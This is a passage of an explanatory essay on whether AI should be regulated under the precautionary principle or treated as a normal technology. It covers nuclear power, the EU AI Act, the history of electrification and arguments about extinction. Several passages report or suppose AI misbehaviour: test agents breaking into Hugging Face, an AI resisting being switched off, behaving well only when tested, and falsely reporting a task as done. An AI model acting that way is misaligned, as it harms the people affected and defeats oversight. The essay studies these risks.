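But gains can last too. Doctors eradicated smallpox, and every later generation benefits. If a permanent loss is infinite because it never ends, a permanent gain should be infinite too. Blocking a technology may also carry its own small chance of ruin. For example, humanity might fail to stop an engineered plague without the help of advanced AI. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing those losses gives the regulator no reason to choose either one. Sunstein said the strong form would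 leave everyone in this position. Kaivanto insists on finite losses, because people can't trade off infinite ones consistently. A regulator could also ignore the size of the harm and choose whichever option has the lower chance of ruin, but would then need to estimate those chances.

Often nobody can estimate the probability of harm well. Suppose the harm would be 100 times the benefit, so the regulator should block the product if the probability of harm is above about 1 percent. If experts put that probability anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, the regulator should allow the product at the low end and block it at the high end. Averaging the two ends gives about 5 percent, which means blocking it. But someone who thinks in multiples would pick 1 percent, which is ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one, and that is almost exactly the threshold. The formula doesn't determine which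 method is right. Kaivanto expects the public to polarise in such cases, because people who distrust the science will rely on their own view of which mistake is worse.

### Nuclear power and the victims of caution

Sunstein points out that a country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more fossil fuel. Coal smoke causes fatal heart and lung disease even when a power station is working normally. Suppose, for illustration, that this pollution kills 20 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill about 160 people a year, or 6,400 over 40 years. The true figure depends on what replaces the reactor, since gas is cleaner than coal and wind is cleaner still. But Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023 while it was still burning coal.

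Caution can also do harm after an accident. The Soviet Union moved about 400,000 people away from the fallout of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Sunstein doubts that the relocation was justified on health grounds overall, because nobody properly compared the radiation exposure it prevented with the anxiety, depression and suicides it may have caused.

An opponent of nuclear power in the 1970s could have made much the same case that people now make against AI. The technology was unfamiliar, experts disagreed about its dangers, and its builders couldn't prove that a terrible accident would never happen. All of that was true, yet caution led to deaths where people burned coal instead. An unknown and potentially terrible danger is therefore not enough by itself to justify caution, and anyone who makes this argument against AI needs to explain how AI differs from nuclear power.

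The most plausible difference between advanced AI and nuclear power is the size of the worst case. Chernobyl was the worst accident in the history of nuclear power, but the rest of the world could still study it and build safer reactors. Taleb and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood. If advanced AI could do harm without such a limit, the lesson of nuclear power wouldn't apply to it. That lesson does apply to a program that reads hospital scans, because its mistakes are limited and doctors can count them. Keeping a good program out of use would harm patients, as closing reactors harmed people.

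### Which conditions AI meets

Ethics Unwrapped argues that the precautionary principle helps very little with AI. It considers the threat serious enough, since many experts think AI could end human life, but argues that experts disagree so much that scientific knowledge may be too limited to justify using the principle. This standard is too demanding, because the weak form of the principle is meant for cases in which experts disagree and requires only that the danger be plausible. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not alarmed, accept that nobody has solved alignment, which is some evidence that the danger is plausible.

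Kaivanto gives the clearest reason to think harm from AI could spread. People can run general-purpose models over the internet or on their own machines, so the models cross borders easily, and an AI assistant could reach any system connected to the internet. It is less certain whether people could undo the harm. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for treating a release as irreversible is therefore much stronger for downloadable models.

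AI also meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities. Kaivanto argues that the possible uses of a general model are so open-ended that nobody can list all the losses that might result from allowing or blocking it, let alone say how likely each one is. For the same reason, his own method works for a particular product, such as the AI tutor, but not for the model behind it.

The condition that people care little about further gains is much harder to meet. A healthy person might happily wait ten years for better AI, but someone with an incurable disease is like the bitten walker. But how much people lose depends on the precaution. A permanent ban could deprive them of every cure that AI would have found, whereas three months of testing would delay those cures by three months. Gardiner's reasoning therefore supports a short delay much better than a ban. His reasoning also requires the delay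 to be safe, which it might not be if less careful developers carried on.

### How precautionary the EU's AI Act is

Ethics Unwrapped says the European Union has applied the precautionary principle to AI through the AI Act of 2024 and a directive on liability for harm caused by AI. However, the Act is only partly precautionary, and the European Commission has since withdrawn the directive, which never became law.

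The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before selling them. This places some of the burden of proof on the companies, as the Wingspread group wanted. But they only have to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and many may do the assessment themselves.

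This resembles the weak form as the Commission explained it in 2000. According to Sunstein, the Commission wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate, consistent with earlier ones, and based on an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Kaivanto writes that the innovation principle also guided the drafting of the Act. As passed, the Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026, and a company can use a successful trial there as evidence of compliance.

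The Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. It exempts military systems and most research done before a product reaches the market. Its outright bans apply to particular uses of AI, most of which harm one person or group at a time. By Taleb and colleagues' reasoning, the strictest rules should apply to any general model that could do irreversible harm worldwide, but the Act lets developers release such a model without a regulator's permission.

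## The case that AI is a normal technology

Supporters of innovation and supporters of precaution argue mostly about whether a company should be free to release a new system. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think the years after its release matter more. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Both transformed society, but gradually, and people stayed in charge of them.

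The word "normal" has misled some readers into thinking that Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, says that they expect profound effects and don't predict that progress in the laboratory will stall. They expect the effects to be slow even if the systems improve quickly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. They would be wrong if most companies reorganised themselves around AI within two or three years and output per worker jumped.

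### Four stages, each with its own delays

They divide the path from a discovery to its effect on society into four stages. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, illustrated them with software:

1. **Methods.** Researchers train language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, until the models can write code.
2. **Products.** Companies build the models into coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run the program to see whether it works.
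3. **Early adoption.** Programmers learn to use the agents. Many began by accepting whatever the agent wrote, and found that this was a poor way to build software that customers rely on.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, professions and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan speculates that every team might one day have software made to order, and that the companies that now sell one program to millions of people might disappear.

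He thinks that adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. An AI system can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference list a different kind of measurement for each stage: benchmarks (standard tests) for methods, experiments comparing people with and without a product for usefulness, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for adaptation.

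Reliability is one reason that good methods don't quickly become good products. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time, and the task has 20 steps. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

An agent that looks impressive when demonstrated on a single step would fail at almost two-thirds of tasks. A company might still use it where an employee can easily check the work, but not to run payroll unsupervised.

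Adaptation is slower because many people have to change together. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. In law, competition may cancel out the gains from AI. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many motions, neither client is better off and the judge has more to read.

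A well-known forecast about radiology left out these delays. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show official projections that the profession will grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the growth to any skill at which radiologists beat AI. Hinton's forecast may still come true later, but a hospital that had followed his advice would now be short of radiologists.

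### Capability, power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety, and they accept that a reader could agree with their economics but reject this argument. People who fear superintelligence often assume that a much more intelligent system would end up in control. Instead of intelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change in the world. A program that judges loan applications better than any banker is very capable, but it has very little power if a loan officer has to sign every decision and the program can't move money. In a blog summary of the essay, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) highlights its prediction that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

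A critic will reply that a capable enough system could gain power by itself, by persuading the loan officer or breaking into the bank's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, casts some doubt on the first prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction.

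The guide also claims that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". It says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That is mostly true of the benefits, but AI can also cause harm during development. According to an investigation that METR published in August 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Nobody had deployed those agents in the economy, so slow diffusion did not protect Hugging Face.

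Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They would protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press, and invest in things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as training, open data and energy supply. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because they think it makes shocks more sudden. Suppose only three companies have a model that is good at hacking, and a thief steals it. Hospitals that had never faced such a model would be easy targets. If weaker versions had been in wide use for several years, the hospitals would probably have fixed their worst weaknesses before the theft.

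Resilience, like learning from air crashes, works only if people survive the early failures. That is a reasonable assumption for scams, biased software and most hacking, but not for a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war.

### Why electric motors took 40 years to change factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adaptation takes decades relies heavily on historical examples. Steam power took even longer than electricity to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains in British productivity came only after 1830 (IMF 2025). At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

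Narayanan discusses the example of electricity at length. The usual account comes from the economic historian Paul David (1990), who compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Economists at the time could not see why computers had done so little for productivity. There was a similar puzzle around 1900. Electric light bulbs had been on sale for about twenty years, and London and New York had had power stations since the early 1880s. Yet an observer would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's retelling.

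In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft beneath the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines. Other belts carried power to the floors above. Longer shafts lost more energy to friction, so owners packed the machines close to the engine in tall buildings. They positioned each machine according to where the shaft ran, even if workers then had to carry half-finished goods from floor to floor. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, so a foreman who needed one lathe for an extra hour had to drive the whole system, and an engine breakdown stopped work throughout the factory.

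When electricity arrived, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the machines stayed in the same places and the workers did the same jobs in the same order. Narayanan compares this with the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for employees.

Engineers then tried giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor, which brought most of the gains. An owner could now arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up a cheap single-storey building. Without belts overhead, there was room for cranes and roof windows, and workers could stop one machine for repair while the others ran. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces the change between 1880 and 1930. He finds that factories used less energy to drive their machines,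 but benefited more from the extra output they got from the same labour and equipment.

Few owners could make all these changes at once. Their old buildings and engines still worked, and anyone who scrapped them early lost money. Electricity was expensive until large power stations could supply whole districts. Architects had to learn to design the new factories, and managers to run them. Electric motors provided about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to provide half. According to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of manufacturers in North Carolina, electricity supplied 80 percent by 1930. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the surge in manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, some 40 years after the first power stations.

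### Slow across the country, fast near a dam

Newer research gives a different explanation for part of the delay. Early power lines could not carry electricity cheaply over long distances, so factories near hydroelectric plants had a big advantage. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses census figures for industries in large American urban counties from 1890 to 1940. It compares industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. A county's other advantages, such as a good port, would help both kinds of industry and so would not distort the comparison.

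Power-hungry industries near the plants were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, productivity near hydropower had grown about 10 percent faster in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than in one at the 25th. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the power-hungry industries near the plants also used more equipment per worker, employed fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled workers, and had a wider variety of jobs. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay that earlier historians had found. They conclude that electricity's effects were slow to reach the country as a whole but very fast wherever cheap power was available.

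The figures cover whole industries within a county, so they don't show how quickly any single factory gained. *Gains from factory electrification*, the North Carolina study, does follow individual factories. It also finds that factories near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify, as were incorporated companies, probably because they could raise money more easily. Both studies suggest that many owners were waiting for power lines and loans, rather than simply being slow to see how to use a motor.

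This weakens the comparison with AI. Anyone with an internet connection can use a new model on the day its developer releases it, without waiting for a power line. The guide accepts that access is now immediate but argues that this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because reorganising is the slow part. Fiszbein and colleagues found that industries reorganised within about ten years once they had cheap power. The historical evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a new technology takes years to yield its benefits, but it gives less support to a 40-year delay. Even a ten-year delay would be too slow for the scenario in *AI 2027*.

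Electrification is also only one case. The economist Paul Krugman considers it a good example but would give equal weight to two others: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radical new technology, and the computer boom of the 1990s, which faded disappointingly early. The computer boom suggests that large gains do not always follow once businesses have adapted.

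### What the adoption figures measure

Both sides cite figures on the adoption of AI, and they often talk past each other because the figures measure different things.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Facebook or Netflix did. The guide calls the comparison misleading because a social network is of little use until your friends join and Netflix required a subscription, whereas anyone curious could try ChatGPT for free. A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. Growth then picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people used it every week. That figure includes anyone who asks for a single recipe, so it measures reach rather than how much people use ChatGPT, but it supports the claim that AI is spreading unusually fast.

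Figures on AI use support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, and use rose sharply. OpenAI removed this barrier by redesigning a menu, so it was not the kind that takes decades to overcome. A survey by the American Medical Association is better evidence. Most doctors said they used AI, but many used it for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024.

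Narayanan's slides estimate what such light use is worth. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI makes each of those hours a quarter more productive, total productivity rises by between

0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125% and 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%.

That is a useful gain, but nothing like a transformation. The estimate dates from 2025, and the hours will have risen since.

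The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI after nearly five more years. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5 percent of factory power to half. This comparison favors AI, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little, whereas the figure for motors measures their share of factory power. The Census data therefore give some support to both sides, since AI is spreading faster than electricity did but nearly four in five firms reported no use.

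Larger companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultants McKinsey, found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The example of the factories would lead us to expect the use of agents to spread faster than their effect on profit. The survey relies on what managers say, though, and the 37 percent figure would not change if a company's small gain became a large one.

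The most detailed evidence comes from software, where adoption is furthest ahead. According to a September 2026 article by the MIT Sloan School of Management, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and faster coding does little to speed up that work. The study supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although a 30 percent rise in releases is large for a new tool.

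None of these figures shows whether Narayanan and Kapoor or *AI 2027* is right. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also expect AI to spread gradually for now, with industries handing over tasks as they come to trust the systems. They expect the break with the past to begin inside the AI companies.

### Research that need not wait for customers

The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI company has to reorganise only itself to use AI in its own research. It already employs people who know how to use AI, and it owns or rents the computers it needs. If its models become good at AI research, the next models will arrive sooner, whether or not any hospital or bank has adopted the current ones. The rest of the economy might be ten years into adapting to one kind of AI when AI companies produce a far more capable kind.

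Critics have made parts of this case. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges from a fairly isolated laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which researchers learn from how people use their products. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI resembles a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity once, and the effect faded when everyone had one. The dynamo led to further inventions across the economy, and the microscope made research itself more productive. If AI is partly like the microscope, the history of factory motors covers only some of its effects.

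Narayanan replies that a laboratory is a poor place to learn most things. He writes in his slides that "learning from the internet is over", and that AI now has to learn by doing. His example is Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years to develop because engineers had to discover rare situations on real roads and could put more cars on the road only as they became safer. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company could develop strong AGI in a laboratory. They regard it as a property of a system together with its surroundings, which a company could reach only through real-world experience. The guide adds that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system.

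The strength of this reply depends on how quickly people can tell whether an AI system has done something well. A computer can check a formal proof or test a piece of code in seconds, but doctors must follow patients for five years to learn whether a treatment keeps them alive that long. The reply is therefore convincing about medicine, teaching and care work, and much weaker about mathematics and programming. AI research is closer to programming, though its experiments use a great deal of computing power. How far it could speed itself up requires a separate calculation. AI companies can also learn from the requests of hundreds of millions of users, so the need for real-world experience may hold them back less than it held back Waymo.

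### What both camps predicted, and what happened in 2026

In the joint essay in Asterisk, the two groups agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their own framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, add that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, if systems could do most jobs, but not yet all, as well as the best people. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033.

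In one of several joint forecasts, the groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on all the main benchmarks that the leading companies cited in 2025. The forecast covered ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy, including its third version. When that version was released in March 2026, the best AI model scored below 1 percent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent with its standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The forecast looks good so far and may have been too cautious.

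Narayanan and Kapoor also expected high test scores to be less informative than they seem. The evidence from SWE-bench, which tests how well AI fixes faults in real software, supports this. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. It also found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems in training. A score on such a test is an unreliable measure of the skill it is meant to test, and even less reliable as a measure of whether the system could replace a programmer.

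Both groups said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They wrote that an AI system might do well on average but occasionally fail in a way no travel agent would, and then falsely report that it had made the booking.

Their forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 also looks doubtful already. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not yet made public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warns that the unchecked results could contain errors. If even a modest share of the results are new and correct, AI can already make discoveries in mathematics, more than two years before the forecast date. People may have chosen the problems, so it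 is debatable whether the model worked independently.

The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years, and that the group said it had shared its findings with Claude. The difference between mathematics and biology fits the objection about laboratories, because AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, and claims in biology still depend on people and experiments.

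### "Unless and until"

Narayanan has become more careful about the limits of his theory. In September 2025, the guide said that its argument held even if AI began to improve itself, although a footnote added that the authors would then be more likely to be wrong. In his July 2026 keynote, he called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some future discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. But he said he wasn't "losing sleep" over it, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

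Narayanan told his audience that the choice between the two views had become practical. Someone who expects AI to replace everybody within a few years might reasonably try to get rich first, while someone who expects it to add to what people can do should spend those years building skills that complement it. He thinks those who choose money may waste the best chance they will ever have to learn.

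The words "unless and until" also limit what the history of electricity can prove. That history can help predict how banks and hospitals will adapt to existing AI, because they have adapted to new machines before. But it can't show whether AI research will speed itself up, because electric motors didn't do research. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that if their theory fails, it will probably fail "wholesale".

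## The case for treating AI as an exception, and the reply

Some of the people who most want to stop advanced AI are enthusiastic about almost every other technology. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and want governments to ban developing superintelligence worldwide. They accept most of the case for letting innovation proceed but deny that it applies to AI far more capable than people.

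### Technology enthusiasts who came to fear AI

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both took part in the transhumanist movement of the 1990s, which hoped technology would lengthen people's lives and increase their abilities. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) counted superintelligent machines among the movement's themes, along with space colonisation and the end of disease. The Extropians, the group around Max More, were especially keen on technology. Goertzel (2000) wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that they wanted to push ahead with "every kind of technology as fast as possible".

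In *Raised in Technophilia*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalled his father saying that if the present system had existed a century ago, governments would have banned cars to protect saddle makers. Yudkowsky grew up distrusting anyone who solemnly remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, and he still thought there was good reason for that distrust. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs but causes at least 20,000 by delaying good ones.

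Yudkowsky's confidence first weakened around 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build machines atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons, perhaps with walls of diamond. He answered that diamond can't withstand a nuclear bomb and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate, he realized that a technology could wipe out humanity. He still decided that people should develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, and only later came to see this as a mistake.

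Other people have taken a similar path. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that he became a technology journalist because technology fascinated him, and says he came to fear AI reluctantly. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that delaying technology does great harm but that AI is fundamentally different. These histories make it hard to dismiss everyone who fears AI as an enemy of new inventions, though they don't show that the fear is justified.

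### Gambling with everyone's lives

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that they oppose technology in *Are you anti-technology?*, on their book's website. They support nuclear energy, research to make people more intelligent, and trials in which doctors infect volunteers to test a treatment. They would let customers decide whether to use a dangerous invention if the customers understand the danger and only their own lives are at risk. They also approve of some technologies that hurt bystanders. London burned a lot of coal as it industrialised, and the smoke gave many people lung cancer, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the world was better off in the end.

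They treat AI as an exception because of the scope of the risk. They think risking your own life is different from risking your customers' lives, and both are different from risking the lives of bystanders or the whole species. They add that the field is immature and the odds are awful.

But scope alone doesn't settle whether AI is an exception. Suppose a village of 1,000 people considers a technology that has a 5 percent chance of killing them all and will otherwise make them all rich. If the whole world considers the same technology, each person faces the same gamble as each villager. The number of people who could die and the number who could benefit are both eight million times as large.

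If the villagers die, people elsewhere can learn from the disaster and resettle the land, but if everyone dies, there will be no later generations. And no one can move away from a worldwide gamble. So people who care about future generations, or about consent, have a reason to treat the worldwide case differently. Someone who counts only people now living needs another reason to refuse the gamble, such as bad odds. Yudkowsky and Soares think the odds are bad enough, but many people who work on AI disagree.

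### Features that may set AI apart

Supporters of the exception usually point to five features of advanced AI, and each has at least a partial precedent.

The first feature is that a failure could affect the whole world. During the Second World War, American scientists checked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it couldn't. Later, CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer, which protects all life from ultraviolet light. The damage built up over decades, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals. AI may therefore belong in a small class with nuclear weapons and engineered germs. Governments already restrict both far more tightly than ordinary products, so AI would not be the only exception.

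AI systems can also pursue goals. An AI system that can plan might work out that it can't achieve its goal if people switch it off, and act to prevent that. A cracked bridge can't hide its cracks from inspectors, and germs evolve resistance to drugs without planning to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence that AI can take harmful steps while pursuing a task, though not that it would resist correction.

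Developers train AI systems instead of designing them in detail, and so understand them poorly. But people have relied on poorly understood technologies before. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Trials could still show whether it was safe, because a pill acts the same way during a trial as after it. But an AI system that can detect tests might behave well only during them.

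Another concern is that AI may replace the people who would correct its errors. Earlier machines replaced weavers and typists, but people still inspected and repaired the machines. Autopilots are a partial precedent. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, let the plane stall, and it crashed. Airlines could respond by training pilots better because they still had skilled instructors and investigators. If AI also did research, inspection and management, people might lose the skills to notice its errors.

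Finally, AI may accelerate its own progress. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but the number of trained engineers has grown slowly. If AI systems did the research, companies could add researchers by adding computers. But progress would not keep accelerating if new ideas became harder to find too quickly.

Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development can still treat it as an exception, because none of the other features is a claim about AI's growth. The case is strongest when the features occur together. A single AI system might be able to spread worldwide, make plans, and carry them out without depending on people who could refuse. An engineered germ can spread worldwide but doesn't plan, and a company can plan but depends on employees who may refuse to carry out the plan.

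### Barnett's economic reply

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, rejects the idea that people can support technology with AI as the only exception. His argument has an economic part and a moral part, and a reader can accept one without the other.

The economic argument starts from simple models of growth. A company today can buy more machines quickly, but it takes about 20 years to raise and educate a new worker. If AI could do people's jobs, companies could add workers as fast as they could build computers, and could use some of the extra output to build more computers. Barnett says such models predict growth at least ten times as fast as today's.

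AI would then produce most innovation and most improvements in living standards. He compares a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology, but most later technologies needed it, so a pause would have held them back too. He thinks stopping AI would likewise remove the source of nearly all growth. As AI's share of growth rises, he expects people who say they oppose only AI and support progress in general to become less believable.

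He is right that a pause could become very expensive. Suppose the economy would grow by 20 percent a year with advanced AI but only 2 percent a year without it. After five years, it would be

1.20⁵ ≈ 2.5 times its original size with advanced AI, and 1.02⁵ ≈ 1.1 times its original size without it.

But if growth of 20 percent a year began when the pause ended, people would reach any given standard of living at most five years later than they would have otherwise. People would lose far more under a permanent ban. Electricity also wasn't a plausible cause of human extinction. If it had been, and a pause had given people time to make it safe, the pause might have been right even though it delayed light bulbs, radios and other electrical devices.

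*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues from history that growth continued after people halted an earlier technology, because other industries drove it. This only partly answers Barnett, who expects AI to be able to do the work of every industry. But a pause on new AI wouldn't take away the technologies that made economies grow before. Companies could also keep finding uses for existing models, which Narayanan and Kapoor think will take decades anyway. Barnett replies that most pause proposals would limit the supply of computer chips for AI, and that this would also make training robots more expensive. He accepts that a shortage of data holds back robots much more than a shortage of chips does.

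His economic argument also depends on AI being exceptional. No single invention, including electricity, raised growth tenfold within a few years, so the safety record of ordinary inventions is poor evidence about a technology that could. AI powerful enough to replace most human work may also be powerful enough to escape human control. If AI is too weak to be dangerous, a pause would probably do much less harm than Barnett fears.

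### Whether successors would make up for the loss

Barnett's moral argument starts from the claim that earlier technologies also ended worlds. To a tribe of hunter-gatherers, its people and way of life were the world. Farming societies killed, enslaved or displaced many such tribes, so farming destroyed what those people cared about. Yet humanity survived, and most people today are glad farming spread. Barnett thinks people who equate the end of humanity with the end of the world make the same mistake the tribe would have made. He expects most future relationships, discoveries and joys to belong to digital minds, and he thinks the outcome matters for them too.

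Barnett expects people and AI to live together peacefully, and he would regard a violent outcome as a terrible tragedy. But he is willing to risk losing the world he knows for progress. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts, he called it "largely arbitrary" to favour human values over those of AI.

Others have gone further. Google's co-founder Larry Page argued in 2017 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, according to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error). He imagined that AI had killed everyone and asked whether it was "so bad" that humans weren't the final form of intelligent life.

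Barnett's comparison with farming fails when we consider who chose to farm. People took up farming to feed themselves and their children, and most would surely have refused had they known it would destroy them. Most of the hunter-gatherers who lost their land never took up farming. Barnett answers that most people aren't choosing to develop AI either. This makes the comparison more accurate, but it also strengthens the case against him, because most of those who would bear the risk haven't agreed to it.

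It is also unclear whether AI successors would have lives worth caring about. If they had no experiences, nobody would enjoy the future they built. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he can imagine stories that would put him on either side. In the optimistic one, future AIs are a lot like humans, only smarter. Even if AIs had rich and happy lives, it would be wrong to kill people to make room for them, just as it would be wrong to kill a family so that a happier one could have its house. *Pausing AI is progress* cites what happened to the Neanderthals as a warning to anyone who is relaxed about a new intelligent species.

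The moral argument also gives little support for haste. Someone who cares equally about every mind that will ever exist should care a great deal about what those minds are like, and not much about whether they arrive in 2030 or 2060. People alive today have the strongest reason to hurry, because they may die before better medicine arrives.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones worked out how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a society that chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Every year of use raises consumption per person by a rate *g*, but brings a probability *δ* that everyone dies. After *T* years, the society has consumption and a chance of survival of

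*c* = *c*₀ × e^(*gT*) and *S* = e^(−*δT*),

where *c*₀ is consumption today.

Let *u*(*c*) be the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. One more year of AI raises wellbeing by about *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also brings an expected loss of *δ* × *u*(*c*). The society should continue as long as the gain is larger, which means as long as

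*u*(*c*) ÷ [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] < *g* ÷ *δ*.

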